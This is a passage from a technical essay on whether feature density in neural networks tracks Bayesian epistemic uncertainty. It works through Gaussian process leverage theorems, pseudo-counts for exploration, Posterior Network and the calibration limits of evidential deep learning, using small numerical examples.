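A Gaussian process is a prior over functions instead of weights. Its kernel k(z, z′) is the prior covariance between the function's values at z and z′, so it determines how much an observation at one point affects the prediction at the other. The most common choice is the RBF kernel, exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2ℓ²), which equals 1 when z = z′ and falls almost to 0 when the points are more than a few length scales ℓ apart.

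D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, explain why the posterior variance of this model resembles density. The variance at z is a constant prior value minus a weighted sum of the kernel values between z and the training inputs. Kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on every example and adds up the bumps, also sums such kernel values. They therefore describe the uncertainty loosely as a constant minus the density.

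The resemblance is imperfect because each example's weight in the sum depends on the other examples. The weights can also be negative, although *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (2021), which makes the same comparison, states that they never are. For example, if two observations with little noise lie on the same side of z, at distances ℓ and 2ℓ, the farther one has a negative weight.

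A theorem gives the exact relation for another family of kernels. Pauwels, Bach and Vert (2018), in *Relating Leverage Scores and Density using Regularized Christoffel Functions*, begin by rewriting leverage as the answer to an optimization problem. Among all functions f with f(z) = 1, find the one that minimizes

∫ f(x)² p(x) dx + λ‖f‖²

where p is the density of the data and the norm ‖f‖ is large for functions that the kernel treats as rough. The leverage at z is 1 divided by this minimum. To make the integral small, f must be close to zero wherever there are many data. If there are few data near z, f can be a wide, smooth bump, so the minimum is small and the leverage is high. If there are many data near z, the bump has to be narrow, which makes f rough and the minimum larger.

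As λ approaches 0, the leverage at z becomes proportional to

p(z)^(d/(2s) − 1)

where d is the number of dimensions and s measures the smoothness of the functions that the kernel allows (roughly, how many derivatives they have). Since s must be greater than d/2, the exponent is always negative, and lower density means higher leverage. With d = 2 and s = 2, the exponent is −1/2, so a density 100 times lower gives a leverage 10 times higher. With s = 10, the leverage would be 63 times higher.

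In high dimensions, leverage can change very little with density. The Laplace kernel, exp(−‖z − z′‖), has s = (d + 1)/2, which makes the exponent −1/(d + 1). With 512 features, a density 100 times lower would raise the leverage by less than 1 percent, and the density would have to be 2⁵¹³ times lower to double the leverage. Densities in hundreds of dimensions can differ by such factors, so ranking by density may still be useful, but a large drop in density doesn't imply a large increase in uncertainty.

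To convert the result into posterior variance, note that Pauwels and colleagues average over the data where the linear formula above sums over them. In their notation, a Bayesian would set λ = σ²/N and multiply the leverage by σ²/N. The posterior variance is then approximately proportional to

(σ² / (N · p(z)))^(1 − d/(2s))

The ratio in brackets is the noise variance divided by a rough count of the examples near z. With separate categories, the bound was the same ratio without the exponent.

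The theorem requires a kernel that depends only on the difference z − z′ and whose Fourier transform shrinks like a power of the frequency, as is true of the Laplace and Matérn kernels. The density must also be positive and continuous at z. The theorem applies to the true density, not a finite sample. If N is fixed and λ shrinks, the leverage eventually depends only on where the individual examples are. Pauwels and colleagues show that a finite sample is good enough if λ²√N is large. With the Bayesian's λ = σ²/N, this quantity shrinks towards zero as N grows, so the guarantee does not apply, though they call the condition loose and expect better ones exist. Their simulations with Matérn kernels closely matched the predicted relation in one dimension.

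They also prove that, for kernels of this family, the leverage at points with no data within some distance grows at least as fast as 1/λ. In Bayesian terms, the posterior variance at such points stays above some positive level however much data arrive elsewhere.

They conjecture that the main theorem fails for the RBF kernel, which they call the Gaussian kernel. In their simulations, a jump in the density affected the leverage well beyond the jump itself. A plausible reason is that functions drawn from an RBF prior are extremely smooth. Knowing such a function exactly on a short interval determines it everywhere, so data in one region carry some information about all the others.

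### What changes when a network learns the features

An ordinary network does not meet these conditions. Its final layer is linear, so the kernel is zᵀz′, which depends on where the origin is as well as on the difference between z and z′. Training also pulls the features of each class together. *MahaVar* (2026) describes work on this pattern, called neural collapse, in which centred features cluster around the final-layer weights of their predicted class. If the features lie near a thin surface or in a few tight clusters, they may have no smooth density over all the dimensions. *MahaVar* also mentions a method that rescales every feature vector to length 1 so that the features are closer to the Gaussian shape that Mahalanobis scores assume.

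Another difficulty is that the network learns its features from the same data as its final layer. *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* applies the leverage formula to the last layer of a network only "if we ignore the uncertainty in the φ mapping", where φ is the feature map. The paper counts learned features as an advantage, since a game-playing network can learn to merge states that differ only in the background while keeping track of a small ball. This helps only if the network has merged the right states, and the leverage formula cannot show whether it has.

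In *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict properties of molecules, with a Bayesian final layer on top of ordinary learned features. They observed how the features and final layer changed together as the training set grew from 1 to 20 percent of the available data. Predictions became more certain, but the average standard deviation of the final-layer weights rose from 0.05 to 0.11. This could not happen in an exact Bayesian linear model with fixed features and a known noise level, because every new example can only shrink the covariance of the weights.

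They attribute the widening to a change in the features. They treat the weights as independent, so the variance of a prediction is Σᵢ zᵢ²σᵢ², where zᵢ is the value of feature i and σᵢ is the standard deviation of its weight. The network learned to produce larger feature values where σᵢ was smaller. When they added a training penalty that disrupted this alignment, predictive uncertainty rose. The independence approximation may account for some of the widening. Even so, training a network on more data changes its feature space, so densities measured before and after are not directly comparable.

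A Bayesian can also place a prior over all the weights of a network, not just those of the final layer. Exact calculation is possible for infinitely wide networks, which are equivalent to Gaussian processes. D'Angelo and Henning find that with ReLU units the prior variance differs across inputs and the kernel does not behave like a measure of distance, so the comparison with density estimation no longer holds. In one test, they trained such a model to tell two handwritten digits apart, then compared the test digit it was least certain about with the clothing picture it was most certain about. The model was less certain about the digit. Because they chose the most extreme examples, this shows that such reversals exist but not how common they are. Networks with cosine units had a kernel close to RBF, and their uncertainty followed the data in low-dimensional examples.

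Approximate Bayesian networks, too, are sometimes more uncertain where density is low. Ancell, Bennett and colleagues (2022), in *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty*, trained one to estimate the brightness of a flash in small synthetic images. Half of the 10,000 training images had no flash, and the network's predictions for such images varied little. Its predictions varied most for flashes of medium brightness. These flashes look very different depending on their position, so each test image had fewer close matches in the training set.

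### An empty region where the Bayesian is certain

The clearest disagreement needs only one feature. Suppose the outcome is y = wx + noise, a straight line through the origin, where the noise and the prior on w both have variance 1. The training set has 100 observations, half at x = 10 and half at x = −10. Since every x² is 100, ZᵀZ is 100 × 100 = 10,000, and the posterior variance of the slope w is 1/10,001. At any x,

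posterior variance = x² / 10,001

The posterior variance is about 0.0001 at x = 1, where there are no data, and about 0.01 at x = 10, where there are 50 observations. An accurate density estimate would be near zero at x = 1 and high at x = 10. The posterior variance is nevertheless 100 times lower at x = 1, because an error in the slope changes the prediction a tenth as much there as at x = 10.

Whether the Bayesian is entitled to this certainty depends on the prior. The same data give very different variances under an RBF prior with length scale 1 and the same noise:

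| Prior | Posterior variance at x = 1 (no data) | Posterior variance at x = 10 (50 observations) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line through the origin | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| RBF kernel, length scale 1 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

A density score marks x = 1 as uncertain, which is wrong if the true function is a straight line but right if the function could bend anywhere. The training inputs are identical in both cases, so no density estimate can distinguish them.

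A density estimate that fits the inputs badly can agree with Bayesian posterior variance by accident. A single Gaussian fitted to these inputs has mean 0 and variance 100, so it assigns a higher density to x = 1 than to x = 10. This matches the linear prior, under which posterior variance is lower at x = 1. Replacing the Gaussian with a more accurate density estimate would make the score a worse guide to posterior variance.

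In a linear model without an intercept, leverage grows with distance from the *origin*, relative to the spread of the data. *Bayesian Bellman Operators* (2021) derives the leverage term for a linear model and gives the common description that it grows whenever the test point is far from the observed data. The point x = 1 is a counterexample, because it is 9 units from the nearest observation and has a lower variance than any observed point.

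In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) use a linear bandit to criticize agents that explore by seeking out low-density states. In this problem, the agent repeatedly chooses a vector x and receives a reward of xᵀθ plus noise, where θ is unknown. They find that a bonus based on the density of past choices does not track the posterior uncertainty about the expected reward. They say this mismatch can lead to arbitrarily poor decisions, even with the best possible features and density model.

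In the example of the line through the origin, one more observation at x = 1 would raise ZᵀZ from 10,000 to 10,001, while one more at x = 10 would raise it to 10,100. A density bonus would send the agent to x = 1, where it would learn about a hundredth as much about the slope as at x = 10. An agent that asked its mentor about the outcome at x = 1 because the density was low there would also learn almost nothing.

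The same example is a problem for a recent attempt to derive density as a measure of ignorance. Ju, Nautiyal and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Pre-trained VLMs via Riemannian Flow Matching*, study models that map images and text into a shared feature space. They define epistemic uncertainty as the posterior variance of the features themselves, and argue for −log p(z) as a proxy in three steps:

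1. The variance is large where the features are sensitive to small changes in the network's weights.
2. Training makes this sensitivity small where inputs are dense.
3. The density of the features is proportional to the density of the inputs.

In the linear example, the sensitivity of the prediction wx to the weight w is x, so it is 10 where the data are and 1 where they are not, the opposite of what step 2 claims. The example shows that step 2 cannot follow from training alone, though it doesn't show that the step fails for the large networks Ju and colleagues study. Ju and colleagues acknowledge that their argument for step 2 establishes a condition only on the average over the data, not at each point, and they call step 3 an empirical assumption. They also fit the density to a separate collection of captioned images, which may differ from the model's own training data.

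### Duplicated data

Suppose an engineer duplicates every observation in the training set and treats the copies as independent observations. In the line example, ZᵀZ doubles from 10,000 to 20,000, and the posterior variance at every x falls by almost exactly half. The fitted density does not change, because it depends on the relative frequencies of the observations, not their number.

Osband and colleagues prove a similar result about dropout, which randomly switches off units of a network during training. Some researchers leave dropout on after training and interpret the variation between runs as Bayesian uncertainty. Osband and colleagues show that the distribution of predictions is the same whether the network trains on one copy of a dataset or many. They concede that the test is somewhat contrived, but an agent that can't distinguish one observation from a thousand will have trouble deciding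 when it has enough data.

This matters if the agent needs a threshold that means the same thing for different amounts of data. The DDU threshold described earlier flags about 1 percent of the training inputs whether there are a thousand examples or a billion. The problem doesn't affect the ranking of inputs, because doubling the data halves the variance almost uniformly, so a benchmark that checks only the ranking would not reveal it. The obvious fix is to multiply the density by the number of examples, which the next section discusses.

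The Bayesian calculation can also go wrong, because halving the variance is only right if the copies are new observations. If they just repeat the same photographs and labels, they add no information, and the unchanged density is the better answer. But if the dataset contains a thousand copies of one photograph and one copy of each of the others, the density rises around that photograph even though the network has nothing more to learn from it. You can't tell from the features alone which observations are independent.

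### Label noise

So far the noise has been the same everywhere. Suppose instead that two categories have 100 observations each, with a noise variance of 1 in one category and 25 in the other. Their densities are equal, but the bounds on their posterior variances are 0.01 and 0.25. In a linear model with varying noise, each example's contribution to ZᵀZ is divided by its own noise variance, so 25 of the noisy observations contribute as much as one of the others.

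Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, include label noise in a method called NUQ. They estimate the probability of a label at x with a local average, as in the argument of Nautiyal and colleagues, with more weight on closer neighbours. With N examples, the variance of the error in this average is approximately

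C · σ²(x) / (N · p(x))

where C depends on the kernel used for the weights. When there are two possible labels and the true probability of one of them is η, the label variance σ²(x) is η(1 − η). This is 0.25 for an even split and 0.0099 if one label has a probability of 99 percent. At equal density, the variance of the estimate is therefore about 25 times higher for the even split. A density score would treat the two inputs alike.

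The formula covers the random error of the average but not the bias that arises if the neighbours' label probabilities differ systematically from that of x. It also requires an estimate of the label variance, which is hardest to obtain where there are few examples. Kotelevskii and colleagues compute this estimate from the same neighbours, so the formula, taken literally, gives zero uncertainty whenever all the neighbours have the same label, however few or distant they are. A Bayesian who started with a uniform prior over the label probability and saw three identical labels would still have a posterior variance of about 0.027.

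The NUQ paper describes DDU's approach as more heuristic than NUQ and illustrates the difference on a toy dataset with two crescent-shaped classes. With 2,000 training points, the two methods gave similar results. With 200, DDU's scores were rough and missed the unreliable area between the classes. However, the paper compares NUQ's *total* uncertainty, which includes ambiguity, with DDU's density alone. DDU relies on softmax entropy to find ambiguous inputs.

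For classifiers, even the direction of the effect depends on the scale. After 100 observations, the variance of the estimated probability is roughly 0.0025 if the true probability η is 0.5 and 0.0001 if η is 0.99. The final layer of a network, however, computes scores that correspond to log-odds, ln(η/(1 − η)). On that scale the variance is about 1/(100 · η(1 − η)), which is 0.04 for η = 0.5 and 1.0 for η = 0.99. The order reverses because a small change in a probability near 1 is a large change in its log-odds. Density is equal for both inputs, so it cannot match the ranking on either scale.

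### Which inference holds under which prior

The inference from many examples to low posterior variance is the safer of the two. If the training set contains m observations at exactly z, the posterior variance at z is at most σ²/m under any Gaussian-process prior with known noise variance σ². Those m observations alone bring the variance below that level, and observations elsewhere can only reduce it further. The bound applies to linear models and infinitely wide ReLU networks.

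If the examples are near z but not exactly at z, the prior must also limit how fast the function can change. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2021), in *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, prove a bound for kernels that depend only on distance and decrease with it. If m examples lie within a distance ρ of z, then

posterior variance at z ≤ k(0) − k(ρ)² / (k(0) + σ²/m)

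where k(ρ) is the value of the kernel at distance ρ. Take an RBF kernel with a noise variance of 1 and neighbours within a tenth of a length scale. The bound is 0.50 for one neighbour, 0.10 for ten and 0.02 for a hundred. If the neighbours can be as far as three length scales away, the bound stays above 0.999 however many there are. An engineer therefore cannot tell whether a region is crowded enough without knowing how quickly the outcome varies there.

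The neighbours do not have to surround z, either. Lederer and colleagues note that the variance can shrink to zero even if all the data lie on a line through z. In two or more dimensions, such data have no ordinary density, which is another reason to be careful with densities fitted to features that lie on a thin surface.

The opposite inference, from few nearby examples to high posterior variance, needs a prior under which observations are informative only about nearby points. The RBF kernel gives such a prior for practical amounts of data. If all N training inputs are at least r away from z, the observations can reduce the variance at z by at most N · k(r)²/σ². With a noise variance of 1, a million examples and a distance of five length scales, this bound is about 0.00001, so the posterior variance is almost exactly the prior variance. For the Laplace and Matérn kernels, the result of Pauwels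 and colleagues about points with no data nearby supports the same inference even with unlimited data.

Low feature density need not mean high posterior variance when the prior lets an agent generalize beyond the region of its data. D'Angelo and Henning describe an extreme case in which a learner considers only two functions, which differ everywhere. Once data from a limited region have identified the right function, no uncertainty remains anywhere. They also fitted data with a repeating pattern, first with an RBF prior and then with a prior that assumes the function repeats. With the periodic prior, the error on held-out data fell from 0.029 to 0.014, but uncertainty no longer rose outside the region of the data.

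They conclude that there can be a trade-off between generalizing well and detecting unfamiliar inputs. The same assumptions that improve a Bayesian agent's predictions also make it confident far from the data. If those assumptions are wrong, the agent is confidently mistaken there, and training data from elsewhere may never reveal the error. A density score flags the input whether or not the assumptions are correct, so an agent that relies on it will sometimes ask for help unnecessarily. That is a reason to prefer the density score when the agent can't trust its assumptions and a mistake would be irreversible.

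Even the safer inference applies only to the average outcome given z. Suppose the feature map sends two kinds of patient to the same z, and a treatment always helps one kind and never helps the other. If the training set contains 5,000 of each, the Bayesian will estimate a success rate of 50 percent with a posterior variance of about 0.000025. This estimate is accurate for the mixture of patients but wrong by 50 percentage points for every individual. A model that receives only z cannot distinguish the difference between the two kinds from label noise, and more observations at z will only reduce its posterior variance for the average.

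## Density as a count of evidence, and networks that predict their own uncertainty

A fitted density does not depend on the number of training examples. The obvious fix is to convert it into a count of the examples relevant to an input. This count would limit the posterior variance, and a rule such as "ask the mentor if fewer than 20 examples are relevant" would mean the same thing for any dataset.

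### Pseudo-counts

Ordinary counting fails when inputs rarely repeat, because almost every photograph or game screen has a count of zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, derived a substitute from a density model, which here means any model that assigns a probability to each possible state and updates after each observation. Let ρ be the probability of state x now, and ρ′ the probability the model would assign to x after seeing it once more. The pseudo-count N̂ and the total n̂ are the numbers that make this change look like ordinary counting:

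ρ = N̂ / n̂  and  ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

Substituting N̂ = ρn̂ into the second equation gives ρ′(n̂ + 1) = ρn̂ + 1. Hence n̂ = (1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ), and

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose the model is a simple tally that has seen x in 3 of 10 observations. Then ρ is 3/10, ρ′ is 4/11 and the formula returns 3. If we duplicate the data, ρ is still 3/10, but ρ′ is 7/21 and the formula returns 6. The results differ because the formula also depends on how much one more observation raises the density. A state with a probability of 0.001 has a pseudo-count of about 10 if another observation would raise the probability to 0.0011, but about 1 if it would raise it to 0.002.

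Bellemare and colleagues tried this on Freeway, a video game in which the player steers a chicken across a busy road. They fitted a simple model to the pixels and tracked the pseudo-count for reaching the far side. It was almost zero the first time and then grew roughly in proportion to the number of crossings, even though the cars were in different places each time. But the pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts, and the fraction differed between events.

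A model can learn the right probabilities and still give the wrong counts. Bellemare and colleagues describe a model that moves its probabilities a fraction α of the way towards each new observation. With α = 1/n, where n is the number of observations so far, this is the same as counting. With α = n^(−2/3), the probabilities still converge to the true frequencies, but recent observations weigh more than old ones. After a million observations with this second setting, a state that occurs 1 percent of the time has a pseudo-count of about 100, although its true count is about 10,000.

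The link to Bayesian learning is a pair of inequalities. Imagine a Bayesian who is unsure which of several density models is right and updates on seeing x. The information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new beliefs and the old ones, a standard measure of how much they changed. If seeing x never lowers the probability that any of the models gives to x, then

information gain ≤ ln(ρ′/ρ) ≤ 1/N̂

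A state with a pseudo-count of 1,000 can therefore yield at most 0.001 nats of information. A low pseudo-count allows a large gain but doesn't guarantee one. The hypotheses are also density models, so the information is about where the states lie, not what happens in them. Someone who has seen a thousand mushrooms of one species, but has never heard of anyone eating one, has a high count and still doesn't know whether the species is poisonous.

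This matters less for a game-playing agent, which observes the reward on every visit. Bellemare and colleagues gave such an agent a bonus roughly proportional to 1/√N̂ for reaching unfamiliar states. In Montezuma's Revenge, where most earlier agents scored close to zero, the agent learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level within 50 million frames of training. The result shows that pseudo-counts can direct an agent to useful new states, and they could do this even if their absolute size were wrong.

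### Counting too much and counting too little

The size of the count matters when a proof or a threshold depends on it. *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* (Ali Taïga, Courville and Bellemare, 2018) studies an exploration algorithm that adds a bonus of β/√N to the estimated reward of an action the agent has tried N times. With exact counts, the algorithm has a probability of at least 1 − δ of acting nearly optimally on all but a limited number of steps.

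Suppose a pseudo-count replaces N and always lies between l and u times the true count. If it is too high, the bonus is too small and the agent stops exploring before it has learned enough, while a count that is too low keeps the agent exploring longer than necessary. The theorem states that multiplying the bonus by √u prevents under-exploration but requires at most u/l times as many steps. Applying it requires knowing u and l, which nobody knows for a density fitted to learned features.

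Without the correction, the two errors have very different costs. If the bonus is √p times its proper size, with p above 1, the number of steps grows by a factor of p. With p below 1, the guarantee holds only with probability

1 − δ/2 − M(δ/2M)ᵖ

where M is the number of state-action pairs times the number of visits each one needs. Take M = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.1. Exact counts give a guarantee of 90 percent. Counts that are 11 percent too high lower it to 68 percent, and counts that are twice too high make the expression negative, so there is no guarantee at all. The agent may still do well, but nothing in the proof says so. An agent that uses a count to decide when to consult a mentor faces the same asymmetry, since overcounting makes it stop asking.

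Pseudo-counts tend to be too high when the density model generalizes, even though generalization is the reason for using one. Suppose the model treats ten states as a group and divides the group's probability equally among them. After 100 observations, 90 of them in the group, each state has probability ρ = 0.09. Observing state x once more raises its probability only to 0.0901, because the model spreads the increase across all ten states. Such a small increase would normally indicate plentiful data, so the formula returns a pseudo-count of 827, although the whole group has had only 90 visits. If only 10 of the 100 observations were in the group, the pseudo-count would be 11. Ali Taïga and colleagues derive a corrected formula that updates the model twice and returns the group's true count. That count is the right number of relevant examples only if the states in the group are alike.

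### Posterior Network

*Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) applies the idea of counting to the features of a neural network. It starts from the Bayesian treatment of a single die or coin with unknown probabilities. The learner's belief is a Dirichlet distribution over probability vectors, with one parameter αₖ per class. The predicted probability of class k is αₖ divided by the sum of all the parameters, and the larger the sum, the narrower the belief. If every parameter starts at 1, all probability vectors are equally likely at first, and each observed outcome then adds 1 to the parameter of its class.

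For an input x, nobody has a list of outcomes observed at x, so the method estimates how many there would be. It has three steps:

1. An encoder network maps x to a short feature vector z.
2. For each class c, a normalizing flow gives the density p(z|c). A normalizing flow is a flexible density model that reshapes a simple distribution through a series of invertible functions.
3. The evidence for class c is N_c · p(z|c), where N_c is the number of training examples in that class. The parameter is α_c = 1 + N_c · p(z|c).

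We can work through the update using the cat and dog features from earlier, with Gaussians in place of the flows and 500 animals of each kind. The density of cats at (4, 0) is 0.0108, so the evidence for "cat" is 500 × 0.0108 = 5.4. The evidence for "dog" is practically zero. Adding 1 to each gives parameters of 6.4 and 1, so the predicted probability of a cat is 6.4/7.4, or 0.86.

| Features | Evidence for cat | Parameters (cat, dog) | Probability of cat | Variance of that probability |
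|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the cat mean | 39.8 | 40.8, 1 | 0.98 | 0.0005 |
| (4, 0) | 5.4 | 6.4, 1 | 0.86 | 0.014 |
| (0, 4) | 0.013 | 1.013, 1 | 0.50 | 0.083 |

At (0, 4), the belief has almost returned to the flat prior, whose variance is 1/12. This is desirable far from the data, and a softmax doesn't do it. With fixed features, duplicating the dataset doubles the evidence, as it should if the copies are independent.

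Earlier second-order networks output the Dirichlet parameters directly, and nothing stopped those parameters from being huge far from the training data. Some of these networks needed out-of-distribution examples in training to keep the parameters small there. In Posterior Network, each class's density must integrate to 1, so the evidence for class c integrates to N_c over the whole feature space. High evidence in one region therefore leaves less for the rest, a constraint Charpentier and colleagues call a certainty budget.

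### Evidence per unit volume

But N_c · p(z|c) is a number of examples *per unit volume* of feature space, just as population density is a number of people per square kilometre. To get a count, we must multiply it by a volume, and Posterior Network in effect uses a volume of 1 in whatever units the features have.

Suppose the feature space has 10 dimensions and we double every coordinate. The same examples now fill 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the volume, so every density falls by that factor, and evidence of 100 becomes about 0.1. Yet the rescaling loses no information. If a linear layer computes the class scores from these features, halving its weights restores the same scores. In the example with cats and dogs, multiplying both coordinates by 10 would lower the probability of a cat at (4, 0) from 0.86 to 0.51, and even for the most typical cat from 0.98 to 0.58.

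Uniform rescaling doesn't change how inputs rank by density, because it changes every density by the same factor. It doesn't affect DDU's decisions either, because DDU's threshold is a percentile of the training densities and shifts with them. But a change of coordinates that stretches some regions more than others can change the ranking. For example, if a single feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, all inputs have the same density. Squaring the feature loses no information, because taking the square root recovers it, but an input whose original value was 0.1 now has a density of 5, and one whose original value was 0.9 has a density of 0.56. A feature map has no privileged coordinates, so whether an input has low density depends on the coordinates that training happened to produce.

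Pseudo-counts avoid part of the problem. When ρ′ is small, the formula of Bellemare and colleagues is close to 1/(ρ′/ρ − 1), which doesn't depend on the units because they cancel in the ratio ρ′/ρ. To apply this version to a Gaussian fitted to 1,000 cats, we refit the Gaussian with one extra cat at z. The pseudo-count is 1,000 at the mean, 111 at (4, 0) and about 7 at (0, 4). Between the last two points, the density differs by a factor of about 400 and the leverage by a factor of 3.4.

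The choice of density model still matters. With 512 features, the pseudo-count at the mean would be only about 3.4, because a Gaussian in 512 dimensions has more than 130,000 parameters and a single extra example moves the fit noticeably. The count would be this low even though the thousand cats are as informative as before about whether the next one is a cat.

One thing that affects the scale in Posterior Network is batch normalization after the encoder, which rescales each feature to have roughly unit variance, often followed by a learned adjustment. Charpentier and colleagues added it because it made training more stable. It doesn't determine how much evidence an example provides, which also depends on the number of dimensions. If a class with 5,000 examples formed a standard Gaussian cloud, the evidence at its centre would be about 800 in two dimensions and about 0.5 in ten. Normalization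 also controls only the overall spread of the features, so the encoder can still pack each class into a tight cluster. In ten dimensions, shrinking a cluster to one tenth of its width makes it ten billion times as dense.

The other influence is the training loss, which is lower for some amounts of evidence than for others. Because the encoder and the densities are trained together, training can reach those amounts by changing how tightly the features are packed.

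The choice of scale acts as a prior. Counting neighbours as evidence about x assumes that their outcomes have nearly the same probabilities as the outcome at x, and the choice of volume sets how far that assumption extends. The length scale of an RBF kernel does the same in a Gaussian process, where engineers treat it openly as a modelling assumption. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) point out in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that at most one outcome is usually available at any exact input, so every estimate of a probability relies on some such assumption of regularity. I would call the scale in Posterior Network an accidental prior, because it follows from the number of dimensions, a layer added for stability and the effect of the loss, rather than from a belief about how outcomes vary.

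### Why minimizing a loss does not yield calibrated self-doubt

A second-order predictor is a network that outputs a distribution over probability distributions, as Posterior Network does with its Dirichlet. Training usually minimizes a loss that compares this output with the observed label. This approach works well for ordinary predictions because losses such as log loss are lowest on average when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. Bengs and colleagues argue that no loss of this kind gives a comparable guarantee for second-order predictions.

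Suppose a learner has seen a coin land once on heads and once on tails, and must output a distribution over the chance of heads. The distribution's loss is the average log loss per toss of a chance drawn from it. This loss is 0.69 for certainty that the coin is fair, 0.83 for the Bayesian posterior from a flat prior, and 1 for the flat distribution. Certainty has the lowest loss after two tosses, just as it would after a billion, because log loss is convex and replacing a spread of predictions with their average can only lower the expected loss. Bengs and colleagues prove that every convex loss has this defect.

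The standard remedy is to add a reward for spread, with a weight λ. This is the loss behind Posterior Network and several other methods. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out exactly what it favours. With log loss, a flat prior and unlimited data, the best output at any training input x has parameters

αₖ = 1 + pₖ(x)/λ

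where pₖ(x) is the true probability of class k. The total evidence is 1/λ. For a fair coin and λ = 0.1, the output is the belief of a Bayesian who has seen 10 tosses, and with λ = 0.01 it is that of one who has seen 100. The true number of tosses doesn't appear in the formula.

Bayesian inference counts the prior once for the whole dataset, but this loss adds the penalty once per example, so the data never outweigh it. For a single coin, setting λ = 1/N would restore the Bayesian posterior. Bengs and colleagues consider letting λ shrink as the data grow, but object that the uncertainty would then come from outside the learner. With more than one kind of input, each kind also needs its own λ. If one category has 900 examples and another has 100, the right weights are 1/900 and 1/100. Setting λ correctly at each input would therefore require already knowing the count that the network is supposed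 to estimate.

Shen and colleagues found an error in some of the original proofs. Bengs and colleagues had taken the differential entropy of a point mass to be 0, but it is −∞, so their theorem about values of λ that are too small fails. Their theorem about values that are too large still holds and can be strengthened, because the output never converges to certainty about the true probabilities for any positive λ.

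In the simulation by Bengs and colleagues, for λ of 0.1 or more, the reported uncertainty fell by about 1.6 bits for each tenfold increase in tosses from 10 to 100,000, close to the rate at which a Bayesian posterior narrows. The results depend almost entirely on λ/N, which suggests that the simulation applied the penalty once per dataset and not once per toss. The simulation therefore illustrates how arbitrary λ is, but not a failure of reported uncertainty to fall with more data. Shen and colleagues did observe that failure in trained networks, whose reported epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant as the training set grew, even though accuracy improved.

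Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, compared the distributions predicted by second-order networks with a reference distribution. To get the reference, they drew many training sets of the same size, trained an ordinary network on each, and recorded how much the predictions at x varied. In a simulation with a known probability curve and 100 resampled training sets, the second-order networks' distributions were far from the reference, especially where there were no training data. None of the values of λ they tried, from 0 to 0.5, made the two match.

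Their theorem about the penalized loss is weaker than the simulation, since it shows only that the output differs from the reference for some λ and some input. The reference also records only how much the predictions vary, so it leaves out bias, such as the error of a straight line fitted to a curve. Jürgens and colleagues conclude that second-order scores can rank inputs but that their absolute size has no clear meaning. They hypothesize that the scores may really be density estimates in feature space.

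### Which criticisms apply to density

The result of Shen and colleagues also applies to Posterior Network, even though its formula includes the number of examples, because training can adjust the volume that a class's features occupy. Charpentier and colleagues set λ to 10⁻⁵, for which the favoured total evidence is 100,000. A class of 5,000 examples can reach this if the encoder spreads its features evenly over a volume of 0.05. With 10,000 examples, a volume of 0.1 gives the same evidence. At the optimum, the volume grows in proportion to the number of examples, which cancels the factor N_c.

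The favoured total is also the same at every training input, common or rare. A flexible enough encoder would therefore even out the differences in density that were supposed to measure evidence. Real training may stop well short of this optimum. Charpentier and colleagues report that λ had fairly little effect on their results, which is possible if λ changes the amount of evidence more than it changes the ranking of inputs.

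The formula for the optimum doesn't specify the evidence outside the training data, but the density constrains it there. Because the density must integrate to 1, the evidence has to be low across most of the feature space. This helps only with inputs whose features fall in the empty regions. When Shen and colleagues trained Posterior Network with two features, the density was low in the empty regions as intended, but the features of out-of-distribution images fell among those of familiar images.

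The argument about incentives does not apply to a density fitted after training, as in DDU. Every training example provides a sample from the distribution of features, whereas nobody observes samples from the "true" second-order distribution. Maximum likelihood therefore rewards an accurate density. DDU avoids the objection because it estimates where the features lie, not uncertainty about the label.

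Second-order predictors may suffice for applications that need only a ranking, such as choosing which examples to label next. But an agent that must decide whether to act alone needs a threshold, and a threshold on evidence depends on the arbitrary scale. Shen and colleagues propose giving the network a meaningful target. They train many networks on random subsets of the data, then train one second-order network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The resulting uncertainty does shrink as data accumulate. However, training takes more computation, and the second-order network copies any error on which all the others agree.

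### Two outcomes for the same input

Another reply is to change the data instead of the loss. With one toss per coin, a box of fair coins produces the same data as a box in which half the coins have two heads and half have two tails, so no loss can reward a learner for telling the boxes apart. With two tosses per coin, both tosses land heads a quarter of the time for the first box and half the time for the second.

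Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, build a method on this. They train a network to predict pairs of independent outcomes for the same input, using ordinary log loss. The network predicts the first outcome, then predicts the second after seeing the first. If it already knows the probabilities, seeing the first outcome is no help. The variance of the true probability of y, among the inputs the network cannot tell apart, is

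p(y) · [p(y after seeing y) − p(y)]

For the box of two-headed and two-tailed coins, the variance is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, and for the fair coins it is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. If every chance of heads is equally common, the probability of a second head after a first is 2/3, and the variance is 0.5 × (2/3 − 0.5) ≈ 0.08. These match the posterior variances a Bayesian with the right prior would compute for the three coins in the earlier table, but here they come from data.

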